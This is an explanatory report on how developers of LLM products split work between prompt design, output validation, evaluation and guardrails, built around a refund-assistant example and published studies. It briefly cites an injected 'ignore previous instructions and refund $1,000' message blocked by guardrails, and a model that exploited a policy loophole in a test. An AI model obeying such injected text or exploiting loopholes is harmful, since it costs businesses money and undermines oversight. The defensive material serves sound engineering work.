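# How developers divide effort between prompt design, validation and guardrails in products built on large language models

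## The four kinds of work in a product built on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and responds to an input with text or calls to software tools. Companies use LLMs in products for customer support, document summaries, code generation and searches of internal records. Many product teams rent access to a model from a provider and never alter it. Instead, they write the harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's inputs, reads its outputs, runs tools and keeps state.

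Making a product built on a language model behave well takes four kinds of work. Prompt design is writing the instructions, examples and context that the product sends to the model. Output validation is automatically checking, while the product runs, that each output is well formed and correct enough to use. Evaluation (often "evals") is measuring how well the system performs on a set of cases, before or after release. Guardrails are mechanisms outside the main model that block, alter or escalate inputs, outputs or actions for safety or policy reasons.

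### One request to a refund assistant

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The kettle cost $62, and the shop lets the assistant refund up to $100 on its own. This assistant is an agent, an LLM system that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task.

The harness first assembles the prompt. The fixed part, the system prompt, contains the assistant's role, the refund policy, the tone to use and the required output format. The harness then adds the customer's message, the order record and a description of each tool. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends starting from a business's existing documents, such as operating procedures and support scripts, and tying every step to a specific action, for example asking for the order number. Engineers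 typically write the prompts, though support and policy staff have much of the knowledge needed. *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and Shankar based on their courses for engineers and product managers, describes an unavoidable tension between keeping prompts beside the code and keeping them where non-technical colleagues can edit them.

The harness then calls the model, which returns either text for the customer or a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and its arguments). Here the first tool call looks up the order, and a later one names the refund tool with the order number and the amount, 62. No money has moved yet, because the model's output is only text until the harness acts on it. The team can add checks before it acts.

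Output validation code in the harness checks that the call parses, that the amount is a number, that the order exists and belongs to this customer, and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. If a check fails, the harness can return the error to the model for another attempt, or stop and show a fixed message. This is conventional programming, and software engineers usually do it.

Guardrails can act at several points, including before the harness calls the main model. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a message tells an assistant to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Small models classify the message for relevance and safety, a moderation service screens it, and simple rules check its length and look for banned patterns. The message reaches the refund function only if it passes these checks. Other guardrails apply to the tools themselves. OpenAI suggests rating each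 tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its actions can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

The $62 refund goes through. A $450 refund would go to a member of staff for human approval, which means a person must confirm an output or action before it takes effect. *Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes the process. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application approves or rejects the pending action, and the same run then resumes. If the reviewer is busy, the application can store the state and continue later.

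Guardrail work involves more people outside engineering. Engineers build the mechanism, but somebody in finance or support has to choose the $100 limit. Support staff handle the approvals and hear the complaints about overblocking, which is when a guardrail refuses harmless requests. A filter for violent language might stop a customer who writes that the kettle nearly killed her. Security or legal staff may also have their own requirements. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues report in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) that at Microsoft, a Deployment Safety Board must approve every LLM feature before release.

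Finally, the harness stores the trace, the full record of the run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. The team reads the traces, labels what went wrong and counts the kinds of failure, a process called error analysis. The team also uses traces for evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains an illustrative eval for a nearly identical case. The shop's records must show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. This check catches an assistant that tells a customer her refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. The trace must contain an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer, all within ten turns. An LLM judge, a model that grades another model's outputs against written criteria, assesses whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had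 looked up.

Evaluation involves the widest range of people. Husain and Shankar want one domain expert who understands the users to be the final judge of quality. At Anthropic, dedicated teams own the evaluation infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the test cases. The company also encourages salespeople and customer success managers to add their own. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate LLM products. Four were software engineers, three were data scientists, and the other twelve worked in research, design or marketing. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and conferences, so the sample cannot give proportions for the industry, but it does show that people other than engineers also do evaluation. Fifteen of the 19 described ongoing work with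 domain experts, such as lawyers who checked legal accuracy.

Whenever the product changes, the team reruns its evals on the stored cases to look for regressions, which are cases that worked before the change and fail after it. The shop may reword its system prompt, or it may carry out a model migration, which means moving the assistant to another model or model version.

### Where validation ends and the other work begins

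Validation checks one output at run time and can change what happens to the customer. Evaluation measures how often the outcome is correct across many cases, such as 183 of 200 stored refund requests, without affecting those customers. The same code can serve both purposes. A function that rejects any refund larger than the price paid can also run over last month's traces and count how often the model proposed one. But an assistant can pass every validation check and still do poorly in evaluation, for example by making well-formed refund calls, within the price paid, for people whom the policy does not cover.

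Validation and guardrails both act at run time, but they check for different things. Validation establishes whether an output is usable, and a guardrail establishes whether an action is allowed. Suppose the model has to return a refund amount. Validation catches "a full refund", which the payment system cannot process, and $620 for a $62 kettle, which is plainly wrong. If the model returns $450 for a faulty $450 television, the call is correct, but a guardrail stops it because it exceeds the refund limit. An engineer can settle the first two cases from the order database, while the third depends on a limit that somebody had to choose.

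Published work often divides the checks in other ways. Husain and Shankar divide them by timing, with guardrails running inside the request, typically within a few milliseconds, and evaluators usually running afterwards. They therefore count checks for malformed JSON (a standard text format for structured data) as guardrails, along with checks for leaks of personal information. Nahar and colleagues also count format and response-structure checks as guardrails. OpenAI's documentation separates automatic checks from human decisions. Guardrails "validate" inputs, outputs and tool behaviour, and people approve or reject actions. Software packages make the categories even harder to separate. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the Guardrails AI library, which enforces data types and factuality through one set of validators. A team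 that installs such a package may do both kinds of work without separating them.

| Check | Kind of work, by the definitions above | Source | Label in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output has the right format and structure | Output validation | Nahar and colleagues | Guardrail |
| The reply fits the company's brand | Evaluation, or a guardrail if a failure blocks the reply | OpenAI's guide | "Output validation", listed as a type of guardrail |
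| The system prompt tells the model not to answer legal questions | Prompt design | An engineer whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed | Guardrail (the researchers call this a misconception) |
| A person confirms an order cancellation | Human approval | OpenAI's documentation | Human review, separate from guardrails |

These differences matter when adding up effort across studies. Suppose an engineer spends a week writing code that rejects malformed refund calls. A survey that uses the Microsoft study's categories would record that week as guardrail work, while a survey with a separate category for validation would record it as validation. Adding the guardrail figure from the first survey to the validation figure from the second would count the week twice, and doing the reverse would leave it out.

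### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Developers can test some parts of the refund assistant with ordinary tests. The function that compares an amount with the $100 limit always gives the same answer for a given amount, so a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code) can compare that answer with the expected one. The parts that depend on the model's output are harder to test.

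A language model may still give slightly different outputs for identical prompts when developers set its temperature to zero, the setting that controls the randomness of its word choices. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this to hardware numerics, sampling implementations and the way servers batch requests together. A test can therefore pass once and fail later with no change to the product. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the developer may then be unable to tell a real defect from chance variation in sampling or a problem in the environment.

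A single pass therefore proves little about reliability, which means consistently correct behaviour over repeated runs, varied inputs and time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 98% figure suits a tool that proposes several drafts for a person to choose from, but the 42% figure applies to a refund assistant, since each customer gets only one run.

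One remedy is to test the success rate instead of a single result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running a task repeatedly, typically 10 to 50 times, and requiring the share of successes to reach a threshold. It sets the threshold at 0.8 for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, to leave room for chance, and at 1.0 for a safety-critical task. The small number of runs limits what either test can establish. With ten independent runs, an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time will miss the 0.8 threshold about 7% of the time. The strict test can pass an assistant that sometimes fails. An assistant that skips the identity check in one conversation out of twenty has about a 60% chance of passing with ten runs (0.95¹⁰) and about an 8% chance with fifty.

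Even without randomness, comparing a reply with one expected answer would fail, because many answers are acceptable. "We have refunded $62 to your card" and "Your $62 is on its way back to you" are equally good replies. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) contrasts most traditional software, whose outputs are predefined and finite, with natural language, where one input can have several valid outputs. A test for the refund reply has to allow different wording but still catch a wrong amount. Acceptability can also depend on the reader. Huo and colleagues note that a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same query.

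Teams often have no agreed definition of a bug. One participant in the Microsoft study of engineers and managers said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. A researcher on an automotive voice interface told van der Maden and colleagues about test sessions in which the LLM did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but the user was delighted. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written but got the customer a better result by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. A shop could well consider such a workaround a defect if the assistant were giving away the shop's own money.

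Writing a fuller specification in advance helps less than one might expect, because part of the specification comes from reading outputs after the system already works in some form. In Husain and Shankar's example, a support agent escalates refunds to a person exactly as the policy requires. Reviewers may realise only after reading several conversations that this process frustrates customers, and then change their idea of a good answer. Husain and Shankar call this shift "criteria drift".

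Some failures never show in the final answer. The assistant might refund the right amount to the right customer without checking her identity, and a developer could discover this only by reading the trace. In longer runs, an early error can stay hidden for many steps. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible at step 50. General-purpose test frameworks have no built-in way to make assertions about a sequence of steps, so the checks developers make when reading traces rarely become automatic tests.

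There is also no accepted measure of how much testing is enough. For ordinary code, a team can measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that its tests execute. Coverage of the harness would not show which sequences of tool calls the tests had exercised, or how many of the ways a customer might ask for a refund they had included. Huo and colleagues find that practitioners instead rely on project-specific judgements, such as a sample of traces or a failure rate the team will accept.

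## What surveys, team reports and code repositories show about the division of effort

A product team could measure how it divides effort by recording the hours it spends on prompt design, output validation, evaluation and guardrails. The larger studies of LLM products instead count people who report an activity, deployed systems, test functions or lines of test code. A percentage in one of these units can't be converted into a percentage in another. For example, if eight out of ten engineers each spend one hour of a 40-hour week reviewing outputs by hand, 80% of the engineers do manual review, but it takes only 2% of the group's time.

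### An estimate in hours

Husain and Shankar report in *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), an entry in their AI Evals FAQ, that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on the projects they had worked on. They tell readers to expect to spend most of their effort looking at data to understand failures, and less on building automated checks.

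Husain and Shankar's estimate of 60–80% for evaluation would mean 240 to 320 hours of a 400-hour project, leaving 80 to 160 for prompts, the harness, validation code and guardrails together. Evaluation would take one and a half times as long as everything else at the low end of the range and four times as long at the high end. Husain and Shankar do not give separate shares for prompts, validation or guardrails.

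It is also unclear what they count as evaluation, which they regard as part of development, much like debugging, and not as a separate budget item. Developers who read traces find many simple bugs, which they fix on the spot. Suppose that in one morning an engineer on the refund assistant reads 50 traces, notices that the assistant quotes an out-of-date returns period, and corrects the system prompt. She has done both error analysis and prompt design, and her team could record the morning under either.

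Programming work can be just as hard to classify. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's development of Claude Research, a system in which several agents search in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the search queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault until it added tracing to the live system. The tracing was harness code, but the team needed it for error analysis.

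Husain and Shankar base their 60–80% estimate on their own project work, but they publish no time records and do not give the number or size of the projects. Their courses also give them a commercial reason to stress evaluation, and clients who hire evaluation specialists may have unusually stubborn quality problems. Even so, they recommend a simple assertion where one can catch the error, and an LLM judge only where the failure justifies the work of aligning it. Their figure is an informed estimate for one group of projects, not an industry average.

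Calendar time, which LinkedIn has published for one of its products, does not show how much effort developers spent. A month of evaluation may mean one engineer working occasional afternoons or five people working full time.

### The Microsoft survey and its 76.6%

Nahar and colleagues used interviews to inform a survey. After four pilot interviews, they spoke to 26 people, mostly managers, engineers and data scientists, from twelve product teams at Microsoft. It was hard to tell who in the company worked on LLM features, so they emailed the survey to all 12,878 people who had committed code to a repository containing LLM code. They received 332 responses, a rate of under 3%. Based on their answers to screening questions, 182 of these respondents went on to the section on LLM work.

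A low response rate makes the survey's percentages less reliable because they depend on who chose to answer, and engineers who were struggling with evaluation may have been keener to do so. It matters less for identifying practices, since one interview can establish that a practice exists. The researchers warn that volunteers may differ from people who ignored the email, and that other organisations may differ from Microsoft.

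Among the respondents, 76.6% reported spending manual effort on evaluation. Interviewees described manual testing as common but laborious, and one said that full automation was impossible "because it requires us to keep our brain on". Nahar and colleagues do not report how many people answered each item, but probably fewer than 182 answered this one, since no whole number out of 182 gives 76.6% (139 gives 76.4% and 140 gives 76.9%).

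In their review of earlier research, van der Maden and colleagues restate the Microsoft survey's finding as teams spending "76.6% of effort on manual testing", but the figure is a share of people, not of work. An engineer who glances at twenty outputs before each release and a colleague who reads outputs all week each count once in the survey, so the 76.6% does not measure the time either spent.

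The same sentence reverses another of the survey's figures. Van der Maden and colleagues write that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms, but Nahar and colleagues print that figure beside the statement that many teams lack such mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. The remaining respondents did not necessarily have proper mechanisms, because some may have been neutral or unsure.

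The first error matters more for the division of effort. Microsoft's 76.6% does not measure time, but a reader who took it as a share of effort would find it within the 60–80% that Husain and Shankar report, and could mistake it for confirmation from a much larger sample.

The survey is better evidence of which practices are widespread. Of the respondents, 57% had defined custom metrics with the help of colleagues and experts, 50.6% had used LLM judges, 44.2% had set up extensive guardrails, and 29.6% had scheduled automatic evaluations. Nahar and colleagues count everyone who had tried a technique as having adopted it, including people who did not find it useful (2.9 of the 44.2 percentage points for guardrails). The figures therefore don't show how much time respondents spent on each technique.

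Surveys of product engineers may also miss guardrail work that other people do. Microsoft maintains a framework of guard lists for all its products, which reduces each product team's workload. A product team's account of its own time would not include the hours spent on that framework. A small company without one would have to do the work itself or buy it from a vendor.

### Deployed agents at many companies

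*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers more than one company. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the developers of 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in a pilot. The agents did work such as processing insurance claims, helping with human resources tasks and diagnosing outages. A 47-question online survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main analysis covers the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

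Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks, an agent conference at Berkeley, a meetup, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and 15 of the 20 belonged to late-stage or mature organisations. Because the study focused on working deployments, a team that spent six months on evaluation and then abandoned its product would not be among the 86, although its division of effort might be especially instructive. Pan and colleagues offer their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

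Respondents could skip most questions, so the denominator changes from one figure to the next. A single sentence of the abstract contains three percentages with three different denominators:

- 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes (60 survey answers).
- 70% rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model (14 of the 20 interviewed teams).
- 74% depend mainly on human evaluation (23 of 31 survey answers).

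Respondents could also select several evaluation methods, so the 74% is the share that used human evaluation, which may not have been the main method for all of them. *Characterizing Agents in Production*, which appears to be another version of the same study, reports these percentages beside a survey sample of 306. A reader could easily conclude that about 226 practitioners relied on human evaluation, roughly ten times the real number.

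Pan and colleagues also asked practitioners to rank five groups of challenges, and 29 did so for deployed systems. Eleven of them (38%) ranked core technical performance first, five (17%) compliance and user trust, and one (3%) transparency and governance. The other twelve ranked either data and model integrity or system integration and validation first. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 38% would run from roughly 23% to 56%.

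On this basis the researchers call reliability the top development challenge, but core technical performance also covers response times, growth in the number of users, and limits on computing resources. Testing and validation fall under a separate category, system integration and validation, which also includes security and connections to older systems. A team that found evaluation hardest might therefore have put that category first and would not be counted in the 38%.

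A ranking of difficulty does not measure time spent. A team may rank reliability first because it remains unsolved, even if the team spent most of the month connecting its agent to an old billing system. Compliance and governance may also rank low because of how these agents are used. Of 67 deployed systems, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, and people often checked the results. A bank whose agent talks to customers could have quite different priorities.

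Human evaluation is also hard to count in developers' hours, because much of it happens after release. Pan and colleagues include domain experts, operators and end users among the people who verify outputs. In one case, an agent recommends how to deal with an outage and an engineer decides whether to carry out the recommendation, so the engineer's decision serves as both evaluation and approval. When a nurse checks insurance paperwork that an agent has prepared, her time is part of the work of making the product dependable, but it would not appear in the developers' records.

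In the interviews, two teams, one working on insurance and the other on outages, reported needing months to collect and label evaluation data. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Instead, they relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions of the product.

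### Tests in public repositories

Studies of code repositories don't rely on people to remember or estimate what they do. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025; current version April 2026) examined 39 frameworks (reusable packages for building agents) and 439 applications built with such frameworks.

The researchers extracted 15,964 test functions from the frameworks and 110,891 from the applications, after removing tests that developers had copied from the frameworks. They sorted samples of 377 and 382, respectively, by hand according to the part of the agent each test covered. They measured testing effort by the number of test functions and by the lines of code in them.

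| Part of the agent under test | Test functions, frameworks | Lines of test code, frameworks | Test functions, applications | Lines of test code, applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data handling | 112 of 377 (30%) | 1,209 of 4,354 (28%) | 149 of 382 (39%) | 1,480 of 4,197 (35%) |
| The model, including its planning | 18 of 377 (5%) | 203 of 4,354 (5%) | 19 of 382 (5%) | 220 of 4,197 (5%) |
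| Prompts | About 1% | Not given | About 1% | Not given |

By both measures, tests of tools and data handling outweigh tests of the model by about six to one in frameworks and seven or eight to one in applications. For comparison, Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research that found tests of the model took 24–30% of the effort in traditional machine-learning projects.

The paper's abstract puts the combined share for tools and workflows at over 70%, which does not match the detailed results. The totals there are 65% for frameworks and 75.6% for applications, but they also cover two other groups of components. One consists of things a developer can observe, such as logs and outputs, and the other is a mixed group that contains guardrails, timeouts, security and configuration. The share for tools and workflows alone must therefore be smaller than these totals.

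The grouping also makes it hard to extract figures for validation and guardrails. Modules that evaluate or validate outputs belong to the tools group, so a test of the refund assistant's validation code would count as a test of a tool. Tests of guardrails are grouped with tests of hosting and rate limits. A test of the agent's final output counts under observable things, not under the model. The model group also excludes the roughly 1% of application tests that use DeepEval, a package that can grade replies with an LLM judge. The 5% therefore understates how many tests examine something the model produced.

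Developers have good reasons to concentrate on the tools. Hasan and colleagues point out that programmers prefer to test things they can control and inspect. More than a fifth of the tests in both samples use test doubles, which are stand-ins for components such as the model or an outside service. Replacing the model with a stand-in lets developers test the surrounding code quickly and repeatably, but it doesn't show how the real model behaves. Grading real replies costs more. The researchers cite a benchmark in which 1,000 evaluations with a top reasoning model cost nearly $79.

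The shares describe only projects that already have tests. To exclude toy projects, the researchers kept only applications with at least two test files, which reduced the number from 1,144 to 439. Ten applications contain about 70% of the application tests, and the researchers sampled each repository in proportion to its number of tests, so around 267 of the 382 sampled functions would come from those ten. The results may therefore reflect the habits of a few large projects more than those of a typical one.

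Counts of test functions and lines of code are also rough measures of effort. Over a quarter of the tests are parameterised, meaning that one function runs with several inputs, so a function may represent two cases or fifty. A developer with a coding assistant can produce a hundred lines of routine tests in minutes, but may spend a day deciding on the expected answer for a three-line test.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) found that developers of 157 open-source agent projects mostly check basic functions and restrict high-risk actions. A second repository study, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), examines how thoroughly developers test the harness.

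### How long hours of evaluation can leave few tests

The findings are compatible because a repository contains only some of what evaluation produces, so a team could spend most of its time on evaluation and still have few tests of prompts and model behaviour in its repository. Hasan and colleagues distinguish evaluation from testing, which verifies that code behaves as intended, and they studied only testing.

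Suppose the refund assistant's engineer spends an eight-hour day on a complaint that some customers received refunds without an identity check. She spends six hours reading 100 traces and finds the check missing in 12 of them. She then spends an hour rewording the system prompt. In the last hour, she changes the refund function so that it cannot run without a completed check, and writes a ten-line unit test for it.

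A time record would show that error analysis took 75% of the day. The repository would show a reworded prompt, a changed function and one new test. Hasan and colleagues would count that test under tools, so by their measure all of the day's testing effort went into tools rather than the prompt or the model.

Some evaluation leaves files, such as stored cases, grading criteria for an LLM judge and scripts that run them. Hasan and colleagues counted only functions in Python files whose names begin with "test_", so a team that kept its cases in a spreadsheet, a notebook or a hosted evaluation service would appear to have no prompt tests. Informal evaluation leaves even less of a record. The practices that van der Maden and colleagues identified include "vibe checks", in which people form an impression of quality from outputs without a formal measure.

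The repository study does not confirm the 60–80% estimate. Husain and Shankar were describing their own projects, whereas Hasan and colleagues sampled open-source software, some of which may have few users and so few traces to read. The maintainers of that software may also do little evaluation of any kind, in which case the test files would look the same.

Hasan and colleagues regard the 1% for prompts as a dangerous blind spot, because a prompt that used to work can fail silently after a provider updates its model. Their count doesn't show how many teams are exposed, since it misses prompt evaluations stored elsewhere. But the interviews by Pan and colleagues give the concern some support, because 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which suggests that most had no obvious way to check for regressions before a changed prompt or model reached users.

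The distribution is different again in published research. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found that testing accounted for the largest share of contributions and work on requirements for the smallest. They also found limited evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation, compared with controlled evaluations. The shares measure what researchers publish, so they can miss work such as the weeks a product team may spend agreeing on a refund policy.

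### The evidence by unit

| Source | Unit counted | Sample | Finding | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evals FAQ | Share of development time, as estimated by the people who did the work | Husain and Shankar's own projects, number not given | 60–80% on error analysis and evaluation | An industry average, or the split between prompts, validation and guardrails |
| Nahar and colleagues | Survey respondents | 182 directed to the LLM section, out of 332 responses at Microsoft; answers per item not given | 76.6% reported manual effort | How much time anyone spent on it |
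| Pan and colleagues, challenge ranking | Survey respondents with deployed agents | 29 | 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, 3% transparency and governance | Time spent, or the difficulty of evaluation separately from other problems |
| Pan and colleagues, evaluation methods | Survey respondents with deployed agents | 31 | 74% used human evaluation | Whether developers, experts or users did the work, and for how long |
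| Hasan and colleagues | Test functions and lines of test code | 377 functions from 39 frameworks and 382 from 439 applications | 30% and 39% of functions test tools and data handling, about 5% the model and about 1% prompts | Trace reading, evaluations stored outside test files, and hours |
| Ge and colleagues | Research papers | 355 | Testing has the largest share of contributions, requirements the smallest | How product teams divide their work |

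## Prompt design: a quick start, then repeated revision

A developer can write the first prompt for a product in a few minutes and see sensible replies the same day. Most of the work comes later, when real requests produce unexpected replies. Each correction changes the prompt used for every request, so the developer has to recheck the ones that already worked.

### From one instruction to a long prompt

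The refund assistant's prompt might begin with two sentences: "You answer customers of an online shop. You may look up orders and issue refunds." In *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2025), Liang, Lin and colleagues report that 11 of the 20 developers they interviewed started with a basic prompt like this, describing the task and how a person would do it. The assistant's developer might then try the prompt on a few invented messages and find that the assistant promises a refund before looking up the order.

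A common remedy is to add an example, such as a sample conversation in which the assistant finds the order, confirms the problem and only then issues the refund. Nine of the 20 developers used examples to get better results, while three avoided them because the outputs began to copy the examples. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) advises against examples of tool use for its newest models, on the grounds that they narrow what the model tries, and recommends designing clearer tools instead.

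The prompt also has to include facts specific to the shop and the customer, such as the returns period and the contents of the order. The developer writes the returns policy into the system prompt and has the harness insert the order record. Choosing what to include takes judgement. *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (Parnin, Soares and colleagues, 2023) quotes an engineer who had to keep cutting material, such as long conversation histories, because it would not all fit. Newer models accept far more text, but the shop still pays for all the text it sends.

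The developer next specifies the output format, because the harness has to read the order number and the amount. One engineer in the same study gave the model a JSON schema (a description of the permitted fields) and got back invented objects that didn't match it. The engineer's team also tried to make the model return a folder structure as a list, but it tended to draw a text diagram, so the team shipped code that reads the diagram. Developers can now handle many of these cases with Structured Outputs, a feature of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI advises them to use it instead of putting the schema in the prompt where possible.

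By this point the assistant handles ordinary requests, and the team adds roughly one rule to the prompt for each failure it finds. These rules might tell the assistant to check a customer's identity before discussing an order, not to promise a delivery date, and to pass any mention of an injury to a member of staff. Few teams could write this list in advance. One developer told Liang and colleagues that about 20% of the requirements were clear at the start and the other 80% came from watching what the model did.

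Eventually the prompt becomes hard to manage, and the team shortens it or splits it up. An engineer in the copilot study called it "a mistake doing too much with one prompt". The shop could use one prompt to work out what a customer wants, and separate prompts for refunds, deliveries and complaints. Each would be easier to read, but the first could send a message to the wrong prompt. Changes to linked prompts can also interact. A developer told Liang and colleagues that two changes that did well separately could combine into "a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification in its coding agent, Claude Code, out of the system prompt into separate files, which the model loads only when needed.

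### How a new rule breaks an old case

Suppose the assistant refunds a customer who reported a cracked kettle, and the kettle turns out to be undamaged. The developer adds a rule: "Always ask for a photograph before issuing a refund." The next conversation about a cracked kettle goes well. Then a customer writes that her parcel never arrived, and the assistant asks her to photograph it. The developer limits the rule to damaged or faulty goods, but the assistant then asks for a photograph of a kettle that switches off too early, a fault that a photograph can't show.

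To check whether the original rule helped overall, the team runs the old and new prompts on 200 stored requests. The old prompt gets 183 right. The new one corrects nine of the failures but breaks six cases that used to work, so it gets 186 right. The rule took a minute to type, but evaluating it required 200 stored requests, a correct answer for each and a decision about whether nine corrections justify six new failures.

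Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measure this effect in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. If a revision corrects R cases and breaks G, the net change is R − G and the churn, their term for the number of changed outcomes, is R + G. The photograph rule has a net change of 3 and a churn of 15. In their experiments, GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. The researchers then compared the original prompt with the selected revision on separate test questions.

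| Task | Model that answered | Test questions | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions about hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Legal questions about hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Multiple-choice questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Following checkable instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Removing private details from queries | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

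The first revision barely changed accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss that it changed the outcome for 17 of the 49 questions. Some of those changes may be chance variation between runs, since the experiments used a single random seed. The last two rows show that a revision can also correct many cases while breaking few or none.

Anthropic describes a similar conflict in Claude Code. The system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default. This was wrong for users with their own preferences and for complex code that needed explanation, but older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted the trade-off. A single request could also contain contradictory instructions about comments from the system prompt, stored instructions and the user. The new version tells the model to match the surrounding code.

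The shop could make the same kind of change by telling its assistant to ask for evidence that suits the reported problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as "always" and "never" for requirements without exceptions, including safety rules and required output fields, and using decision rules for matters of judgement. Following that advice, the shop would use "always" for the identity check but not for the photograph. But a more general rule gives the model more room to choose badly, so the team still has to rerun the 200 cases.

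### What developers reported in the early studies

Parnin and colleagues published their interviews in December 2023, when many software engineers were working with language models for the first time. They spoke to 26 engineers who were building copilots, meaning assistants inside software products. Fourteen worked at Microsoft, and the researchers used a recruiting platform to find the other 12, who worked at a range of companies. Participants had to work mainly on AI features, for at least 20 hours a week.

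The engineers described prompting as time-consuming trial and error, and one called it "more of an art than a science". Many started in playgrounds, web pages for trying out prompts, and then struggled to turn a promising result into something a product could use. Testing added more work. One engineer ran every test ten times and counted seven successes as a pass. Others kept spreadsheets with hundreds of example inputs and outputs, which they had to update by hand whenever the prompt or model changed. An engineer who tried to automate the tests had to stop because they cost too much to run.

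The researchers excluded people with extensive backgrounds in data science or machine learning, so inexperience may explain some of the frustration. But Liang and colleagues found that practice did not remove it. Their 20 participants had already written a median of ten prompts for use inside software, yet 11 were not confident that they understood how the model would behave.

Developers build that understanding by repeatedly forming an expectation about the model, writing an instruction based on it, reading the outputs and revising the expectation. Because nobody can step through a model as they would through ordinary code, some participants resorted to random changes to fix errors. Others asked the model to explain its answers, although earlier research had found that such explanations may not reflect how it reached them. One participant said the changes were large in the first iterations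 and much smaller once the prompt had matured. Another repeatedly thought a prompt was really good, then tried different inputs and found it terrible.

Both studies rely on what participants remembered or chose to show, and neither timed the work. Both cover work with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but thought developers would still need to learn how each model behaves and test for it. In a follow-up, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), Liang, Yang and colleagues listed 50 things that developers need to know while changing a prompt. They checked 72 research and commercial tools and found that 16 of these needs had no support. Even where tools existed, most developers found the information by hand.

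### Prompts in deployed agents

Pan and colleagues surveyed how teams wrote prompts for deployed agents in the second half of 2025. Of the 53 respondents who answered this question, 34% wrote fixed prompts entirely by hand and 45% drafted them by hand with help from an LLM. Only 9%, about five respondents, used automatic optimisers. Of the 20 interviewed teams, one had explored automatic optimisation. These teams preferred methods that they could control and understand, and that let them make changes quickly.

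Fewer people (33) reported the length of their system prompt in tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

| Length of system prompt | Share of 33 respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 52% |
| 500 to 2,500 tokens | 24% |
| 2,500 to 10,000 tokens | 12% |
| Over 10,000 tokens | 12% |

The group with the longest prompts contains only four agents, so the survey shows that such prompts exist in production but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In the interviews, long prompts typically belonged to agents that serve outside clients and need many restrictions. These prompts had often grown as teams added exceptions, policies and specialist instructions. A startup quoted in OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) shares a 29,000-token prompt across its agents.

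Shortening a prompt like this is difficult if nobody remembers why each rule is there. *PrefPO* (2026) cites a study in which practitioners did not document 78% of their prompt changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evals after each removal. In a sample of OpenAI's internal runs with coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evals.

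A customer-service team should not expect the same reduction. Many of the deleted instructions had compensated for weaknesses in older models, but a refund prompt also contains decisions that no model could work out, such as a 30-day limit on returns. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to keep examples and style guidance that express a product requirement or correct a measured gap.

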